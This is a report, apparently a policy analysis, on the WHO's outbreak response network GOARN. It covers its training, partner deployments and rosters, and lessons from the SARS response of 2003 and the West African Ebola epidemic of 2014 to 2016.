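The Steering Committee noticed early on that partners had plenty of epidemiologists, microbiologists and clinicians but few people who could lead a mixed team in the field. GOARN's partners and the WHO ran their first course in outbreak leadership in 2005, according to Mackenzie and colleagues. The training programme now has three main tiers. The second is a simulated outbreak, in which teams interview officials, analyse data and revise their plans as the situation changes, and the third focuses on leadership.

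An intermediate course, tier 1.5, introduces people to international work before they attempt the simulation. Matsuzawa, Takagi and colleagues (2025) report in *Japan’s contribution to strengthening global health emergency workforce capacity* that Japan's national centre for global health ran six of these courses from 2019 and trained 175 people. But only 17 of the 47 partners in the 2022 survey had staff who had taken part in any tier.

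GOARN (2017) adopted a framework for evaluating whether the courses work. For a network that lends staff, an obvious measure is the share of trainees who later go on a mission. Matsuzawa and colleagues report how many people were trained but not how many of them went on missions.

South Korea shows that institutions can belong to GOARN without deploying anyone. *Opportunities and aspirations* (Kim and Tak, 2025) reports that the country's three partners had made no deployments through the network in 15 years. Kim and Tak both work for the Korea Disease Control and Prevention Agency, one of the three partners, so they had no motive to understate its record. The agency did send an officer to the five-day simulation in 2018 and lend a staff member to the Geneva secretariat for a year in 2019. The officer later used the training against COVID-19 in Korea and passed it on to new investigators,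 so Korea benefited from the network without sending experts to other countries through it.

Kim and Tak recommend simpler administrative procedures and a roster of qualified staff. Japan already has something like this. In December 2022 it set up a national coordination centre, which is GOARN's focal point there, runs training and organises deployments for the country's 19 partners. Its roster, which works as a mailing list, has more than 200 experts. Between January 2020 and May 2025, Japanese partners made 147 offers of help, and 50 people went to 15 countries.

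About one person was deployed for every three offers. Matsuzawa and colleagues don't explain why the other offers didn't lead to deployments. A mailing list is less than a full roster because being on it doesn't show that an employer has agreed to release the person at short notice. But it saves each hospital and university from searching alone and gives the WHO one place to call.

Japan's success is hard to measure exactly because the sources disagree. Matsuzawa and colleagues count 50 people in a little over five years, while Salmon and Effler find only 47 Japanese deployments from 2000 to 2024. Either the two groups define a deployment differently or GOARN's database is missing some. Salmon and Effler warn that records may be incomplete, particularly for the early years. The broad pattern of concentration probably holds, since a great many missions would have to be missing to overturn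 it, but the exact shares are less reliable.

None of these remedies deals with cost. Partners in the 2022 survey asked for subsidies. WHO's strategy lists payment for experts' time among the barriers to reduce and mentions a World Bank fund as a possible source of money. In 2025 Salmon and Effler questioned whether partners could keep bearing these costs through a large or long emergency.

Partners also made two cheaper suggestions. One was to pair inexperienced staff with people who had been on missions before, which would help institutions whose staff can't qualify because they have never been on one. The other was remote work, which interested 31 of the 47 and would suit people with young children or a laboratory to run. GOARN has little experience of remote work, though. Salmon and Effler mention only one expert who supported a team remotely during COVID-19.

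### The Emergency Corps and teams checked in advance

The WHO has also tried to connect the bodies that send people to emergencies. It launched the Global Health Emergency Corps at the World Health Assembly in 2023, according to its *Global health emergency corps framework*. The Corps consists of the experts in ministries and agencies who already manage health emergencies, and the network that connects them. *Introducing WHO’s Global Health Emergency Corps (GHEC) Framework*, from the International Association of National Public Health Institutes (IANPHI), says the framework is meant to link existing ways of sending extra staff, share information and promote joint training.

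GOARN is one of those existing ways. Better links between programmes could help, for instance, by revealing that two of them are relying on the same laboratory scientist. But links alone don't increase the number of scientists or make employers more willing to release them.

The Corps also draws on the WHO's Emergency Medical Teams, which *Strengthening regional preparedness and surge workforce* (Salmon, 2024) describes as complementary to GOARN. These teams of clinicians and support staff travel as a unit to treat patients. The WHO checks them against standards before a crisis, so a government that accepts one knows roughly what will arrive. GOARN, by contrast, mostly assembles individuals after a request goes out, and has to check their qualifications while the outbreak is growing.

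A team checked in advance has to keep its members trained and its equipment in order, even in years when nobody requests it. A fixed team also doesn't suit a request for one person who understands an unusual parasite. GOARN's looser method is better for finding rare skills. But half of its deployments in the Western Pacific records were for epidemiology and surveillance, a predictable need. The network could check a pool of epidemiologists in advance, with their employers' consent on file, and continue searching partner by partner for everyone else.

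To do that, GOARN would need to know what capacities its partners have. In its 2022 strategy, more than 20 years after it began, GOARN promised to map them, and Parry and colleagues recommended the same thing two years later. In September 2026, partners from the Western Pacific met in South Korea and catalogued the expertise available in their region. WHO reported that more than 100 experts from 56 institutions attended. The region had 94 partners by then, and they had supported nine experts on six missions that year before the meeting.

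The partners said they needed more capacity in three areas: water, sanitation and environmental health; biological, nuclear and radiological emergencies; and cybersecurity and the resilience of critical infrastructure. By the last, they meant keeping hospitals and other essential systems running through digital disruption, not testing or containing AI systems. Still, a computer attack on a hospital is a health emergency that epidemiologists can't fix, and the people who can are more likely to work for technology companies and security agencies than for the health institutions that make up most of GOARN.

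## SARS in 2003: field teams and shared laboratory work

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) was the first outbreak in which several governments needed GOARN's experts at the same time. A previously unknown virus caused the disease, a severe pneumonia that sickened 8,098 people and killed 774 between November 2002 and July 2003, according to GAO's *Emerging Infectious Diseases* (2004). GOARN was three years old and had about 115 partners. Until then it had mostly sent people to one country at a time, often for diseases that specialists already knew, such as Ebola and cholera.

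During the SARS outbreak, GOARN sent experts to the affected cities. It also connected laboratories, doctors and epidemiologists who worked together remotely, by telephone and on a restricted website. The remote work is particularly relevant to AI institutes, whose experts may seldom need to travel.

### From Guangdong to a global alert

The first known patient fell ill in Foshan, in China's Guangdong province, on 16 November 2002. Later that month a Canadian system that scans news reports for signs of disease picked up stories about an influenza outbreak in mainland China. Heymann and Rodier (2004) recount in *Global Surveillance, National Surveillance, and SARS* that the WHO asked the Chinese authorities for information on 5 and 11 December. A detailed reply on 12 December reassured the WHO. It covered 23 influenza samples and showed a normal number of cases for the season.

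The reply may well have been accurate. Chinese and GOARN epidemiologists later concluded that Guangdong had probably had two outbreaks at once, ordinary influenza and the first wave of SARS. Both the reports that reached the WHO and the reply concerned influenza.

Guangdong's SARS epidemic peaked in the first week of February, according to *Epidemiologic Clues to SARS Origin in China* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2004). On 10 February the WHO's Beijing office received an email about an infectious disease that had supposedly killed more than 100 people in the province. The next day, 87 days after the first known case, China's health ministry reported about 300 cases and five deaths. It soon added that the outbreak was coming under control.

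On 21 February a doctor who had treated patients in Guangdong checked into a Hong Kong hotel while ill. He infected at least 12 guests and visitors on his floor, and they took the virus to hospitals in Hong Kong, Hanoi, Singapore and Toronto. Carlo Urbani, a WHO official, examined one of these patients in Hanoi and alerted the WHO's regional office on 28 February. Urbani later died of the disease. A WHO team reached the Hanoi hospital on 8 March, when 14 of its staff were ill, according to WHO's *Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS)* (2003).

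The WHO issued a global alert on 12 March, after assessing the situation with its teams in Hanoi, Hong Kong and Beijing. Viet Nam had cooperated early and received a team before the alert. By 15 March the WHO had reports of more than 150 cases, and it issued a stronger alert naming the disease and describing how doctors could recognise it.

### Teams in China, Hong Kong, Viet Nam and Singapore

Asian governments mostly asked for senior people with long experience. According to GAO, WHO staff in Geneva and Manila processed contracts and sent teams out within 48 hours of a request. GAO does not list the missions or say whether 48 hours was typical or the best case.

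A team of five experts went to China and reviewed patient data to improve the detection of cases in Guangdong. A team of four in Hong Kong included environmental engineers, who helped investigate how SARS had spread through a housing complex. In Hanoi, members of the WHO team and local doctors jointly wrote *Clinical Description of a Completed Outbreak of SARS in Vietnam, February–May, 2003* (Vu, Leitmeyer and colleagues, 2004). They came from Vietnamese hospitals and from institutions in Germany, Australia, the United States, Sweden and Britain.

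The number of people who went is hard to establish. The Institute of Medicine's *Learning from SARS* (2004), the record of a US workshop, contains one account by WHO staff and another by LeDuc and Pflieger of CDC. Their totals differ from GAO's and from those in GOARN's own database, which Salmon and Effler analysed.

| Count | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 115 specialists | Sent to Asia through GOARN, from 26 institutions in 17 countries | GAO |
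| 80 specialists | Sent with the help of the WHO's regional office in Manila, in addition to the 115 | GAO |
| 116 experts | Hired by the Manila office as short-term consultants | Institute of Medicine |
| 92 deployments by 84 people | CDC staff sent to 11 countries and areas, including Taiwan, Canada and Switzerland | Institute of Medicine |
| 78 deployments | GOARN's records for China, Singapore and Viet Nam, 22 from within the region and 56 from outside | Salmon and Effler |

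The figure of 78 is probably too low. CDC counted 38 deployments to China, Hong Kong, Singapore and Viet Nam during SARS. GOARN's database also lists 38 CDC deployments to the Western Pacific, but that total covers every emergency from 2000 to 2024. Unless CDC sent nobody else to the region through GOARN in those years, either the database is missing some SARS deployments or CDC arranged some of them directly.

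GAO reports that CDC supplied about two-thirds of the 115 GOARN specialists. That share matches CDC's own figures only if it includes the 30 people CDC sent directly to Taiwan. Without them, CDC made 49 deployments in Asia, equal to about two-fifths of the GOARN total. Either way, a single national agency supplied a large part of the response.

The SARS epidemic brought GOARN close to its limit with about 8,000 cases. A senior CDC official told GAO that the agency might have released fewer people if the United States had had many cases of its own. CDC's deployments averaged about three weeks, so it soon needed replacements and began looking for them in state health departments, hospitals and universities. LeDuc and Pflieger thought it fortunate that the outbreak peaked before CDC ran seriously short of people. WHO officials in China could not get experienced epidemiologists or hospital infection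 control specialists through GOARN and had to search outside it. Some partners complained that requests from Geneva, Manila and WHO's country offices were poorly coordinated.

### How rival laboratories identified the virus

WHO staff spent the weekend of 15 and 16 March telephoning leading virus laboratories. They wanted laboratories with broad experience, access to samples from SARS patients and a record of working with the WHO. All 11 they asked agreed to join. These were in Canada, France, Germany, Hong Kong, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, and two more, in Beijing and Guangdong, joined in early April. The WHO modelled the arrangement on its influenza network, which dates from 1947, and drew on some of the same laboratories, so it could rely on trust that already existed.

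Virologists ordinarily compete to publish first on a new virus, so they agreed to a few rules for sharing their findings. Members could use one another's data only to advance the joint project, and they needed approval from the laboratory that had produced the data before passing them to outsiders. The WHO also kept laboratory data separate from countries' official case reports to avoid discrepancies between them.

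Under these terms, laboratories gave up fairly little by sharing. Each kept control over what outsiders learned of its discoveries and got samples and results that it could not have obtained alone. Dutch and Japanese scientists had an obvious reason to join, because their countries had no cases at first, so they depended on others for material.

The members spoke by telephone every day. They used a secure website to share electron microscope pictures, testing methods, genetic sequences and results, including negative ones. They also shipped samples to each other so several laboratories could test material from the same patient by different methods.

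The laboratories' first lead was wrong. On 18 March German scientists reported particles that looked like a paramyxovirus, a member of the family that includes measles and mumps. A Hong Kong laboratory found signs of human metapneumovirus, which belongs to the same family. Two days later the WHO announced in its *Disease Outbreak News* (2003) that research was focused on these viruses.

The Rotterdam laboratory, which had discovered human metapneumovirus, sent a car overnight to collect samples from Frankfurt and sent test kits to Singapore and Hong Kong. By 21 March it had found no metapneumovirus in any of the Frankfurt samples. The same day, scientists at the University of Hong Kong emailed the others that they had grown a different virus from two patients. Patients' blood showed rising levels of antibodies to it, while blood donated long before the outbreak had none. By 23 March CDC had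 identified a coronavirus.

Some patients still tested positive for metapneumovirus, so the laboratories had to work out which virus made people ill. They used Koch's postulates, criteria for proving that a microbe causes a disease. One criterion is that the microbe should produce the disease in a healthy animal. Scientists in the Netherlands infected monkeys with the coronavirus, with metapneumovirus or with both. The coronavirus alone caused the full disease, metapneumovirus alone caused only a mild inflammation of the nose, and the two together caused no worse illness than the coronavirus alone. The laboratories had taken about a week to identify the coronavirus as the likely cause and more than three further weeks to prove it, and they jointly announced the result on 16 April.

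*SARS, the First Pandemic of the 21st Century* (LeDuc and Barry, 2004) reports that laboratories in Hong Kong, Germany and Atlanta isolated the virus almost simultaneously. This suggests that a good laboratory with the right samples would soon have found it without the WHO, but the three were already exchanging information, so their results are not independent evidence. Sharing probably helped most clearly by quickly correcting the mistaken lead, since a laboratory that worked alone and kept detecting metapneumovirus could have spent weeks on it.

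Scientists also continued to compete. The WHO wrote in May that they had set aside their natural rivalry over publication and prestige, which was a slight overstatement. CDC's paper, *A novel coronavirus associated with severe acute respiratory syndrome* (2003), appeared online on 10 April, six days before the joint announcement, although it relied on specimens from patients in seven countries. But *Newly discovered coronavirus as the primary cause of severe acute respiratory syndrome* (Kuiken, Fouchier and colleagues, 2003) was a joint paper by scientists from the Netherlands, Hong Kong, Singapore, Britain, Germany and France, together with the WHO's Klaus Stöhr. The rules allowed both kinds of publication, which may be why nobody refused to join.

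### What doctors and epidemiologists could do by telephone

The WHO set up a similar group for clinicians on 20 March, and more than 50 doctors in 14 countries eventually took part. At first they held two calls a day. They pooled data on their patients and shared chest X-rays, which were then among the main tools for telling probable cases from suspected ones. They also compared treatments, considered which procedures put hospital staff at risk, and worked out when a patient could safely go home. A doctor who had never seen SARS could learn from colleagues in Hong Kong who had treated dozens of cases.

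In a third group, 32 epidemiologists from 11 institutions studied how the disease spread and which measures would limit it. The WHO used the groups' findings in more than 20 guidelines and recommendations. Officials in Canada, Hong Kong and Taiwan objected that the WHO had weak evidence for advising people not to travel there, and that it did not explain how it decided to issue or withdraw such advice.

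The groups depended on people on site to examine patients, ask whom they had met, take samples and count cases before anyone in Rotterdam or Geneva could analyse anything. Heymann and Rodier describe how GOARN teams in Viet Nam and Hong Kong gathered clinical information on the first Hanoi patient and others with similar symptoms while laboratories tested his specimens.

Remote work and travel therefore solved different problems. Daily calls let a few specialists help in many places, so a virologist in Rotterdam could help colleagues in Frankfurt, Singapore and Hong Kong in the same week. A visiting infection control nurse could help only one hospital at a time, but she could watch how its staff took off their gloves and masks, and do work they had no time for.

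Remote help was easier to recruit, too. Every laboratory the WHO telephoned agreed to take part, whereas GOARN could not fill some of its posts in China. The laboratories kept their staff at home, so they gave up much less than an employer that sent an epidemiologist abroad, and they were studying a virus that might soon reach their own countries. *SARS to novel coronavirus* (McCloskey and Heymann, 2020) reports that the WHO set up three such groups again when a new coronavirus appeared in Wuhan.

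### What ended the outbreak

The WHO declared SARS contained on 5 July 2003, less than four months after its first alert. The discovery of the virus had done little to contain it, because there was no vaccine or specific treatment and the first tests were poor. One antibody test was reliable only from about 20 days after symptoms began, another only after ten days, and the genetic tests missed many cases. By 28 March, nearly three weeks before the laboratories announced the cause, Viet Nam had gone five days without reporting a new case.

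Older public health methods did the most to contain SARS. Hospitals isolated patients and protected their staff, while health officials traced patients' contacts and often quarantined them. According to the Institute of Medicine, these methods worked largely because infected people without symptoms rarely, if ever, passed on the virus. A hospital could therefore stop most transmission by quickly isolating everyone who was ill. For the same reason, participants in the institute's workshop thought quarantining healthy contacts was probably the least effective measure, but nobody had measured how much each one contributed. If people had spread SARS widely before they felt ill, the same teams and advice would probably have failed.

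Local authorities also carried out nearly all of this work. Guangdong's epidemic had passed its peak before any foreign team arrived or the WHO issued an alert. Beijing had 2,521 probable cases, and its hospitals admitted more than 100 patients a day in late April, according to *Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome, Beijing, 2003* (Liang, Zhu and colleagues, 2004). The city responded with isolation, contact tracing, quarantine and special SARS hospitals. CDC, the largest lender of staff, made 17 deployments to mainland China during the outbreak. The people it sent may have given very good advice, but they were too few to trace the contacts of thousands of patients.

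The best evidence that international action helped comes from the alert of 15 March. The virus reached Hanoi, Hong Kong, Singapore and Toronto before the alert, and all four had serious hospital outbreaks. The WHO reported that, after the alert, every country with imported cases, "with the exception of provinces in China", prevented further spread or kept it very low. The WHO was assessing its own warning, and its wording obscures a large failure in Taiwan, which it lists under China. Taiwan had 344 cases by 18 May, many of them among hospital staff. Still, the contrast between places that the virus reached before and after the alert is large enough to suggest that the warning helped. The WHO had based it partly on information from the teams in Hanoi and Hong Kong, so those teams may have protected people far from the hospitals where they worked.

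In the Institute of Medicine volume, WHO staff credit national authorities with controlling SARS and say the WHO played an important part in prompting and coordinating that work. That seems about right. GOARN probably helped countries recognise SARS sooner and avoid each other's mistakes, but no study has estimated how many cases this prevented.

### When a government delays an invitation

China asked the WHO on 10 March for technical and laboratory help with the Guangdong outbreak. A team of five, led by the virologist John Mackenzie, reached Beijing on 23 March. According to the WHO, China agreed on 28 March to join the laboratory, clinical and epidemiology groups and to report cases electronically from the whole country. It did not give the WHO permission to visit Guangdong until 2 April, 50 days after its first official report and 23 days after its request for help.

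The WHO had no legal way to enter sooner. The International Health Regulations then required governments to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever, and the WHO needed a government's consent to investigate an outbreak in its country. The 2005 revision kept the consent requirement.

*Progress in Global Surveillance and Response Capacity*, a ten-year review, attributes China's late reporting of SARS to weak field investigation and laboratory testing in southern China as well as to a lack of openness. Officials in Guangdong had produced a detailed report on the disease two weeks before China announced the outbreak, but nobody shared it with the WHO or other governments. Beijing had no system for collecting case numbers from all its hospitals, so the authorities themselves did not know how many people were ill. A network that lends experts can help with weak laboratories once a government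 lets it in, but it can do little if the government prefers to hide the outbreak.

The WHO had some ways to work around an uncooperative government. It heard rumours through news reports and emails before it received official figures, and it could study the disease in Hanoi and Hong Kong, where the authorities were willing to work with it. It could also embarrass a government. On 16 April its team in Beijing publicly expressed strong concern about inadequate reporting, an unusual step for an organisation that depends on governments' goodwill. Four days later China's leaders removed the health minister and the mayor of Beijing from their posts and declared a nationwide war on SARS. GAO credits pressure from the WHO, the US government and the international media with helping to change China's policy, though nobody can tell which mattered most.

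By then the virus had been abroad for two months. China's first official report was late, but it had reached the WHO ten days before the sick doctor arrived in Hong Kong. A team in Guangdong during those ten days might have noticed how readily the disease spread among hospital staff and warned neighbouring cities. But an earlier invitation might not have been enough, because the WHO was then most worried about a new strain of influenza and the ministry had described the outbreak as coming under control.

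Taiwan had the opposite problem. Its authorities asked the WHO for help in March, soon after their first imported case, but Taiwan is not a WHO member. The WHO passed the request to CDC, which sent 30 people between March and July, more than it sent anywhere else. They found that Taiwan's slow method of classifying cases had created a large backlog. On their advice, the authorities began sorting patients simply into "suspect" and "probable" cases, so that hospitals could isolate people before a final diagnosis. CDC and Taiwanese officials told GAO that this helped to stop the outbreak. The WHO formally joined the response later, after its Director-General decided that it should, but at first Taiwan got help only because a GOARN partner could act on its own.

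## Ebola in West Africa, 2014 to 2016: a late and undersized response

GOARN reached the West African Ebola epidemic early but left too soon. Its first team set out for Guinea six days after a laboratory identified the virus, when there were just over 100 suspected cases. About seven weeks later, GOARN wound down its operation because the outbreak seemed to be ending. The epidemic eventually reached 28,652 reported cases and 11,325 deaths, more than 99% of them in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone (Tappero, Cassell and colleagues, 2017, *US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and Its Partners’ Contributions*).

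### The first teams and the false lull

The virus spread unnoticed from December 2013 until March 2014. Joanne Liu, president of Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), told a workshop that Ebola outbreaks often begin undetected, but that this phase typically lasts about eight weeks (National Academies, *Global Health Risk Framework*, 2016). On 22 March a French laboratory confirmed Ebola in samples that MSF had sent from Guinea. The first GOARN team left on 28 March, according to the WHO, without needing anyone to declare an international emergency first.

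In *Between Securitisation and Neglect*, Honigsbaum (2017) uses interviews and internal WHO emails to describe what happened next. By mid-April the WHO was coordinating about 65 foreign experts in Guinea, and that number doubled as Ebola reached Liberia and Sierra Leone. Official case counts then fell. Guinea recorded at most 50 new cases a week in May, Liberia recorded none after 9 April, and GOARN wound down its response in mid-May.

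David Heymann, who helped to design GOARN, later criticised this decision. He said GOARN normally waits for two full incubation periods, or 42 days, to be sure that an outbreak is over. But this rule only works if health workers are finding the patients. In June, both CDC and the WHO were wrongly confident that Liberia was free of Ebola because it had gone 42 days without a recorded case.

Many patients in Guinea hid and stayed away from the treatment units amid rumours that foreign medical teams were stealing blood. Armand Sprecher, an MSF doctor, recalled that the few who arrived in Guéckédou, in the south, were close to death. If the outbreak had been ending, he would have expected many admissions but few confirmed cases. The government made the outbreak look even smaller by announcing only confirmed cases. A senior WHO specialist complained in July that it did so to reassure foreigners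 in the mining industry.

Mourners at a healer's funeral in Sierra Leone caught the virus and carried it home. It had been in the country for at least four weeks before the first case was recognised on 24 May. The only laboratory in the border region that could track Ebola was at Kenema's hospital. A researcher there recalled having "two and half people to monitor 300 contacts". The WHO sent one epidemiologist through GOARN. In the last week of July, Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone had more than 250 new cases.

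### How many people came, and when

Two events in July made the danger harder to ignore. A sick Liberian-American lawyer flew to Lagos, one of Africa's largest cities, and infected 19 people there before he died. Two American missionaries then caught Ebola while caring for patients in Liberia's capital, Monrovia. In a news release on 31 July, WHO (2014) called for several hundred more people. On 8 August its Director-General, Margaret Chan, declared an international emergency.

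CDC had promised to send 50 experts within 30 days and had more than 50 in West Africa in under two weeks, according to a CDC (2014) press release. Larger deployments took longer. In mid-September President Obama pledged 3,000 troops for Liberia, and on 19 September the UN set up the UN Mission for Ebola Emergency Response. Almost 900 US government personnel had deployed by 25 October, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. and International Health Responses to the Ebola Outbreak in West Africa*. Global Ebola Response Coalition (2015) minutes from mid-January record that new cases were at last falling across the region.

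The table's September case count comes from WHO's *Report of the Ebola Interim Assessment Panel* (2015), the main independent review. The final row draws on *Infection prevention and control of the Ebola outbreak in Liberia, 2014–2015*, which gives the closest figure to a final GOARN total.

| Date | Size of the epidemic | People sent from abroad | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late March 2014 | 111 suspected cases | First GOARN team leaves | Honigsbaum; WHO |
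| Mid-April to mid-May | At most 50 new cases a week in Guinea in May | About 65 experts, then about 130 | Honigsbaum |
| End of July | About 1,400 cases in total | More than 120 WHO staff and hundreds of aid workers | National Academies; WHO |
| Mid-September | More than 7,000 cases | UN mission begins; US troops promised | Interim Assessment Panel; Honigsbaum |
| Mid-January 2015 | 21,408 cases | US troops, foreign medical teams and the UN mission at work | Global Ebola Response Coalition |
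| March 2016 | 28,652 cases | More than 900 experts sent through GOARN since the start | Tappero and colleagues; *Infection prevention and control* |

Only about one in 20 of the eventual cases had occurred by the end of July, a week before the declaration, and three-quarters by mid-January. The declaration was late, but most people fell ill in the months after it, while governments were still finding staff, building treatment centres and arranging transport.

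GOARN's own contribution is hard to count. In a paper published in October 2014, when the epidemic was already the largest Ebola outbreak on record, Mackenzie and colleagues listed 77 deployments to the three countries but gave no date for the figure. The later total of more than 900 experts dates from before the emergency formally ended. Honigsbaum says the WHO deployed 1,000, and a WHO brochure, *Ebola Outbreak Taking Action From Response To Recovery*, gives nearly 2,000 for the WHO and its partners. The totals probably differ because they include different groups of people. Even 900 experts would be about a quarter of all those GOARN sent anywhere between 2000 and 2024.

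CDC's effort was larger, with about 2,000 deployments totalling some 80,000 person-days, according to Stehling-Ariza, Lefevre and colleagues (2017), in *Establishment of CDC Global Rapid Response Team to Ensure Global Health Security*. That is two-thirds of the person-days GOARN recorded across all emergencies in 24 years. Some of CDC's staff went through GOARN, so the two totals overlap. Even so, one national agency with its own money and employees could send far more people into the field than GOARN usually does.

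### Why the WHO raised the alarm late

Chan appointed the Interim Assessment Panel at the request of the WHO's Executive Board. Its six members came from outside the WHO, and Barbara Stocking, a former head of the charity Oxfam GB, chaired it. The Panel called the delay in declaring an emergency unjustifiable and blamed it on leadership, money and politics.

Experienced WHO staff in Geneva and Africa had warned that the outbreak was serious, but their warnings either did not reach senior leaders or did not persuade them. The Panel described an organisation that was used to giving technical advice and reluctant to challenge governments. The WHO also had little money to act with. Countries' fixed dues covered less than a quarter of its programme budget, and it had no core emergency fund. After budget cuts between 2011 and 2013, its outbreak and emergency team for the whole African region had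 fewer than ten people.

In an internal email in June 2014, Keiji Fukuda, who was in charge of health security, warned Chan that affected countries could see an emergency declaration as a hostile act. A colleague wrote that it could hurt a country without helping public health. They had reason to worry, because after the declaration more than 40 countries restricted travel or trade more than the WHO advised, and airlines cancelled flights that response teams needed. The WHO was also wary because critics had accused it of overreacting when it declared an emergency over swine flu in 2009.

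Honigsbaum puts less weight on courage and more on what specialists believed about Ebola. Earlier outbreaks had infected about 2,200 people, mostly in remote parts of central Africa, and basic hygiene and isolation had stopped them. In May 2014 Heymann himself told a meeting in London that Ebola was too virulent to keep spreading if hospitals took proper precautions. A leading CDC specialist came home from Guinea that month believing cases had peaked. A bolder Director-General would have heard much the same from many of the best-qualified advisers. But it was possible to see the danger at the time. WHO fieldworkers in Guinea had urged a drastic change of course in mid-April, and MSF was also raising the alarm.

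A separate review by Harvard's Global Health Institute and the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine placed less blame on individuals. According to Honigsbaum, it attributed the slow response to unclear responsibilities within the WHO and among its member states. Charles Clift of the think tank Chatham House told the National Academies workshop that he had yet to see an objective analysis of what the WHO did wrong, and that an earlier declaration would probably not have changed the response on the ground.

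Clift's doubt is hard to settle because, although help increased after 8 August, the Lagos case and the evacuation of the two missionaries happened at almost the same time. Kevin De Cock, who led CDC's mission in Liberia, thought the evacuation and a later case in Texas did most to change opinion abroad. Liu said the declaration prompted action but also set off a panic that drew attention away from patients. An earlier declaration would probably have helped somewhat, since each week of delay left more cases to deal with, but it would not by itself have produced nurses or beds.

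At the workshop Chan defended the WHO by stressing governments' failures. The three countries could not detect the virus early, and the WHO could not give orders inside a sovereign state. One government at first refused visas to some members of a WHO team. By contrast, Mali, Nigeria and Senegal quickly detected their first imported cases and prevented further spread or soon stopped it. Chan's explanation fits the first months well, when the virus was spreading undetected, but it doesn't explain why warnings from the WHO's own staff had so little effect in April.

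The WHO could declare an international emergency or declare nothing, so officials who feared the consequences of a declaration had no smaller step to take. One of the Panel's proposals was an intermediate level that would alert other countries earlier. The 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations, which took effect in 2025, instead added a higher level, the pandemic emergency.

GOARN's own mistake was to leave, and an earlier alarm would not have corrected it. GOARN could start work at a government's request, but nothing obliged it to stay once the official count fell. The Panel's later findings suggest a better test for when to leave. In 2015 health workers in Guinea were still finding patients who were not on any list of known contacts, which showed that they were missing chains of infection. If GOARN had required most new patients to come from known contacts before it wound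 down, it might have recognised that the lull of May 2014 was false.

### What visiting experts could not supply

An epidemiologist can find an Ebola patient, but the patient also needs safe transport, a bed and a nurse. In August 2014 Monrovia had too few beds, and desperately ill people lay in the streets. The WHO's list of most urgent needs that summer started with doctors and nurses and also included logisticians and data managers. GOARN can ask its partners for some of these people, but it doesn't own treatment centres, vehicles or aircraft.

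MSF cared for about a third of the 15,000 patients with confirmed Ebola. Twenty-eight of its workers caught the virus, and nearly half of them died. The WHO also built treatment centres, a task that both it and its critics regarded as outside its usual role. There were too few laboratories at first, but 32 eventually deployed to the three countries and Nigeria, and Chan said that testing gradually approached the speed and precision of testing in wealthy countries.

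The Panel thought soldiers could help with construction and transport, provided that civilians stayed in charge. US forces in Liberia worked under civilian authority, but British forces in Sierra Leone at first did not. The Panel also advised the WHO to make standing agreements with other UN agencies for transport and purchasing, so that it would not have to build its own fleet. These agreements may matter as much to GOARN's experts as a longer list of partners, because contact tracers can do little without vehicles.

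Expert advice also failed when people had no reason to trust it. Early public messages stressed that Ebola had no treatment, which gave sick people little reason to come forward. Funerals spread the virus, but when Guinea's government restricted traditional burials, residents attacked foreign workers. The Panel thought anthropologists and local women's groups should have had a larger role from the start.

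A separate outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo that August ended within three months with only 66 cases. Jean-Jacques Muyembe, a Congolese virologist with decades of Ebola experience, sent local teams to arrange burials that were safe and still followed custom. The country had dealt with Ebola before, so the outbreak isn't a fair test of what the same methods could have done in Monrovia. Muyembe also sat on the Panel, which may partly explain its emphasis on communities. But Chan, whom the Panel criticised, also called community engagement decisive. In Liberia and parts of Sierra Leone, people began avoiding physical contact and isolating the sick largely on their own initiative, so it is hard to say how many infections the foreign experts prevented.

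The UN mission was meant to bring this help together. According to the Panel, it succeeded in raising money and political support but did less well in the affected countries, where it bypassed the UN's existing system for coordinating aid and took two critical months to establish itself. The Panel strongly advised against creating such a mission again. It preferred a regional coordination centre that partners had staffed with their own people. The centre cost less to run, but the UN mission replaced it after only about two months, so nobody knows how well it would have worked during the worst of the epidemic.

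### Short missions and lost knowledge

The Panel heard consistently that missions were too short. Newcomers had to rebuild relationships their predecessors had only just formed, and information got lost in the handovers. Some newcomers also lacked the skills for the job. As late as 2015, some experts said they did not know whom they reported to, although GOARN's rules are supposed to settle that before anyone travels.

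CDC's experts typically stayed for 30 days. Stehling-Ariza and colleagues, who worked at CDC, acknowledge that this rotation disrupted the response, but say that doubling its length could have harmed the agency's other programmes by keeping so many people away for longer. CDC partly made up for the short stays by sending people back. According to *CDC’s Response to the 2014–2016 Ebola Epidemic*, by Dahl, Kinzer and colleagues, 455 of about 1,450 responders went more than once. That is nearly a third, compared with about one in nine of the people in GOARN's Western Pacific records.

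The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC), the EU's disease agency, had more trouble. CDC and the WHO asked it for help in November 2014 because both had run short of senior French-speaking experts for Guinea. ECDC had never organised a field operation on this scale. *Evaluation of ECDC Ebola deployment in Guinea* (Kokki and Safrany, 2017) reports that it sent 62 experts through GOARN over the following year, on missions planned to last four to six weeks. They made 69 trips, so at most seven of them went more than once. ECDC recruited almost half of the experts from outside its own staff, either from EU member states or through individual applications.

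In the evaluation, 87% of those consulted agreed that the ECDC teams had added value. This is weak evidence, since ECDC's own staff carried out the evaluation and only 14 of the 89 people they consulted came from outside the operation. The evaluators' criticisms are more informative, because the agency had little reason to invent them. They found problems with choosing experts, preparing them for travel and keeping ECDC's normal work going while those experts were away. They recommended setting up rosters, providing training and deciding in advance which activities the agency could drop in an emergency.

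Terms of service also caused delays. According to the Panel, there were no standard arrangements for medical evacuation, insurance or death benefits, and agreeing on them during the epidemic took a long time. An employer could reasonably hesitate to send a nurse to an Ebola ward before it knew who would fly her home if she fell ill. The WHO and its partners could have solved this problem before the epidemic, unlike a shortage of French-speaking epidemiologists.

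### What the WHO and CDC built afterwards

The WHO welcomed the Panel's report and promised a single emergency programme, an emergency workforce and a fund for the first stage of a response. It referred the idea of an intermediate alert to a committee that would review the International Health Regulations. MSF's Liu said the report had many strong points on paper, but she asked how it would lead to action when the region still had 20 to 25 new cases a week.

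The WHO Health Emergencies Programme began in 2016 and combined the WHO's previously separate work on outbreaks and humanitarian crises. The Panel had wanted such a body to have a clear chain of command, so that in the gravest emergencies the country team would report directly to the programme's head rather than through the regional office. The programme was likely to be a stronger coordinator for GOARN, but it gave the WHO no new power over partners' staff.

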